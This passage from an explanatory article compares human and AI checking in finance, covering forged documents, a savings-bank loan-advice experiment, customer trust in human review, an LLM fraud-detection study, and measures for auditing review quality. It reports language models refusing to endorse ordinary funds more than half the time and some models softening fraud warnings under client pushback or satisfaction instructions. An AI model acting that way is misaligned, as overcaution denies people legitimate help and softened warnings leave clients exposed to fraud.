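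It also helps a firm that people and models make different errors only if the firm knows which to believe when they disagree. On 18.8% of images, people were right and most of the models were wrong. On 10.4%, the models were right and most people were wrong. Most of those images were fake, which favoured the people. In an office where nearly every receipt is genuine, most disagreements would be false alarms by staff, because the models never rejected a genuine image. People and models were both wrong on 15.2% of images, which a firm could settle only with other evidence.

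### Bankers with the final say

For financial advice, the most direct evidence on what a human reviewer adds comes from Yang and colleagues' field experiment at a German savings bank in autumn 2021. The bank was considering offering its customers a new investment, personal loans to strangers. The researchers used a statistical prediction model rather than a language model. They trained it on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training.

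Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. For each loan, they saw the same seven facts as the AI model and recommended whether a typical customer should invest. They then saw the model's risk rating and made a final recommendation. As an incentive, the researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. They were right about three percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues' finding that human involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice rests on this result, but they had too few bankers to detect a modest effect. Judging by the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about eight points to a gain of about two.

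The bankers don't appear to have improved the recommendations either. Each recommendation was either right or wrong, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 30 recommendations in 100, and the bankers got about three fewer right, so they must have corrected 13 or 14 of the AI's mistakes and made 16 or 17 new ones. But the bankers had no information that the model lacked and couldn't contact the borrowers, so the experiment tested a second opinion on the same evidence, which should be the least useful kind of check.

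### Customers who followed the banker

In the second stage, customers visiting two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. To give them a real incentive, a lottery paid some of them the actual result of one decision. The researchers analysed 130 customers in three groups. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and another heard that it came from a banker working with an AI. The third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

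For four of the loans, the AI alone and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI and 79.2% when they knew a banker was involved. The gap across all ten loans was 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers, and 21.3 points for the riskier loans alone. Hiding the AI's role from customers made no significant difference, so they don't seem to have valued the combination of banker and AI more than the banker alone.

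Customers who knew about the banker's involvement also earned more, by an estimated 45%. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to loans that return nothing, so it doesn't mean that these customers earned 45% more money. They benefited because seven of the ten recommendations were right.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test online in 2024 with 87 participants. This time everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it about seven points more when a banker had worked with the AI. They had guessed beforehand that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time, so a high opinion of bankers' accuracy can't explain the difference. Emotional trust fits the results better, especially among people unsure about their own decisions.

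This trust doesn't depend on how carefully the person checked. If the 58-year-old's adviser signs the software's portfolio without reading it, the client may feel as reassured as if the adviser had spent an hour on it.

Weak review can therefore do more harm than no review. Suppose 100 clients receive a bad recommendation. At the rates above, about 68 would follow it if it came from an AI alone and 79 if a banker was involved. The banker has to stop about 14% of bad recommendations (1 − 68.3/79.2) to keep the number of clients who follow them from rising. With the adjusted gap of 15.5 points, the figure is about 18%. The calculation assumes that a banker's involvement makes bad advice as persuasive as good advice. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors is well above this threshold, but if a reviewer approves everything, more clients follow bad advice than with no review. Yang and colleagues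 warn of this over-reliance and call for firms to keep monitoring the quality of the advice.

### Models that warned about fraud more often than people

A firm might instead have another model do the checking. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven models, all now superseded, with 1,201 American adults. Both played an adviser to someone considering an investment. Of the 12 investments, three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legal, and six were frauds, such as a fund that promised 40% a year and never fell in value.

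The person asking for advice was either neutral or already keen to invest, in which case they argued with any warning. Each model went through each version 20 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations, while each human participant assessed one investment.

| Share who endorsed the investment at first | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funds | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but legal investments | 41.1% | 0.5% |
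| Frauds | 13% to 14% | 0% |

An enthusiastic client didn't weaken the models' first warnings. Under further pressure, between 16% and 26% of people stopped warning about a fraud, while the models dropped the warning in at most 8% of their replies. GPT-4o mini's warnings became much milder when the client pushed back, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

The gap between models and people is less certain under pressure than at the start. GPT-4o coded the models' replies, including its own, and a planned comparison with human coders was not done. When a Claude model later coded 250 replies, its results agreed with GPT-4o's on which ones contained a warning. The main figures for people come from their own reports of whether they were still warning the client. When GPT-4o coded what people wrote to an enthusiastic client, only 4% to 12% had dropped their warning. More than a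 quarter of people's second replies were too short or off-topic to code.

The models had a perfect record on fraud across 1,680 conversations, but these repeated only six frauds, and each description included the signs that gave the fraud away. The human participants were members of the public, so a licensed adviser might do better, although most participants scored well on a short test of financial knowledge.

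The models were so cautious that they declined to endorse ordinary funds more than half the time. But they gave hardly any warnings about those funds, which shows they could tell ordinary funds from frauds. A firm's instructions can also weaken its own checker. When Powdthavee told the models to maximise user satisfaction, they still warned about every fraud, but less strongly.

These results support using a model to read every item for known warning signs. A model doesn't get tired or have to face a disappointed client. But the results provide no evidence that it would catch the forged payslip and W-2 that match each other.

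### The case for human checking

A person can find information that isn't in the file. The underwriter learned the applicant's real salary by calling payroll, and the adviser learned about the flat by asking about the next five years. Lara reports that some AI-generated documents now need a second review, a comparison with the institution's usual patterns or a conversation with the customer. A year earlier, she could recognise most such documents within seconds because they listed payments to "grocery store" instead of a named shop.

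People also know what is normal in a particular trade or town, as the participant with the burnt toast did in a small way. They can also be held accountable. A named underwriter can explain a refusal to the applicant, reconsider it, and lose her job for approving files she never opened. A firm can't discipline a model, so if no person is responsible for a decision, there may be no one who has to deal with a mistake.

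Open banking also brings in evidence from outside the file, so that advantage isn't unique to people. People are harder to replace in deciding what to ask. Software can detect that an employer's deposit is $650 lower than the payslip, but the underwriter has to judge whether an explanation about a second account makes sense and what would prove it.

### The case against

Human checking is slow, and its quality is hard to maintain. The invented lender needs about 7,500 hours a year to read its documents and follow up the flags, and still passes 40 forgeries. Practitioners told Inscribe that manual review took 10 to 15 minutes a document, according to Valleskey, whose company sells a faster alternative. At that pace, the reading alone would take 16,700 to 25,000 hours a year. If the lender hires too few people to do this properly, they will skim, and they will see little reason not to after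 long runs of genuine files.

Human review can also lead a firm to weaken its other safeguards. Suppose a lender's software stops 70 of 100 forgeries. The lender then adds an underwriter to check every file after the software does and, because she is there, makes the software less strict to reduce false alarms. The software now stops 50. If she catches 15 of the other 50, the two together stop 65, fewer than the software did alone. Everyone may still believe the lender is safer, because each file now goes through two checks.

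The argument against human checking is strongest where people read everything and can consult only the file. Most of that argument doesn't apply to enquiries to outsiders, but a lender can't simply replace all its reading with enquiries. The 7,500 hours would allow about 45,000 ten-minute enquiries. Even if they all succeeded, enquiries about randomly chosen documents would expose only about 45 forgeries, while reading exposes 60. Enquiries are more useful than reading only if the lender can target them well, for example at income documents for large loans or at files where two records disagree.

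### What a firm could measure

A firm can find out which description fits its own review by keeping five measures. Each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted errors | Planted errors caught, divided by errors planted | The planted errors are easier than real ones |
| Overturn rate | AI recommendations that reviewers changed, divided by those they reviewed | Many of the changes may be wrong |
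| False-alarm rate | Genuine items flagged, divided by all genuine items | It also falls when reviewers stop looking |
| Time per item | Typical time, and the share of items below a realistic minimum | Someone can spend a long time on the wrong thing |
| Losses found later | Losses traced to items that passed review | They appear months or years late, if at all |

A firm can also use planted errors to measure how often two checks miss the same ones, if it runs both checks on the same files. With 200 planted forgeries and two checks that each miss 40%, about 32 forgeries would get past both checks if their misses were independent, 64 if the second check missed 80% of what the first missed, and 80 if both missed the same forgeries. These numbers are far enough apart for the firm to tell which is closest to its own result.

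The planted files need regular updates. Inscribe's count of AI-generated documents dipped in August and September 2025. Burke and Burke attribute this partly to changes in the hidden data that AI tools leave in files, which temporarily made Inscribe's detector miss more of these documents. A lender that tracked only the number of flagged documents might have concluded that fraud was falling.

An overturn rate, like an approval rate, means little without a record of which decisions were right. The savings bank's log would have shown active oversight, although the advice got no better. In lending, that record will always have a gap, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender could fill part of the gap by approving a small random sample of the modest loans its reviewers wanted to reject.

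The false-alarm rate is easier to establish, because follow-up usually shows whether a flagged document was genuine. Time per item is most useful when compared with the minimum time the check requires. If adding up a bank statement by hand takes at least three minutes, a reviewer who passes most statements in forty seconds isn't adding them up.

Among these measures, only losses reflect forgeries that nobody expected. Random checks on passed documents are a poor substitute when forgeries are rare. The invented lender would have to confirm about 2,400 passed documents with their issuers to find one forgery that its reviewers had missed. So when a false payslip leads to a loss, the lender should record which checks the payslip passed and what evidence each check used. A single loss reveals little, but if the software and the underwriter keep passing the same kind of edit, the lender would do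 better to replace one of those checks with a call to the employer.
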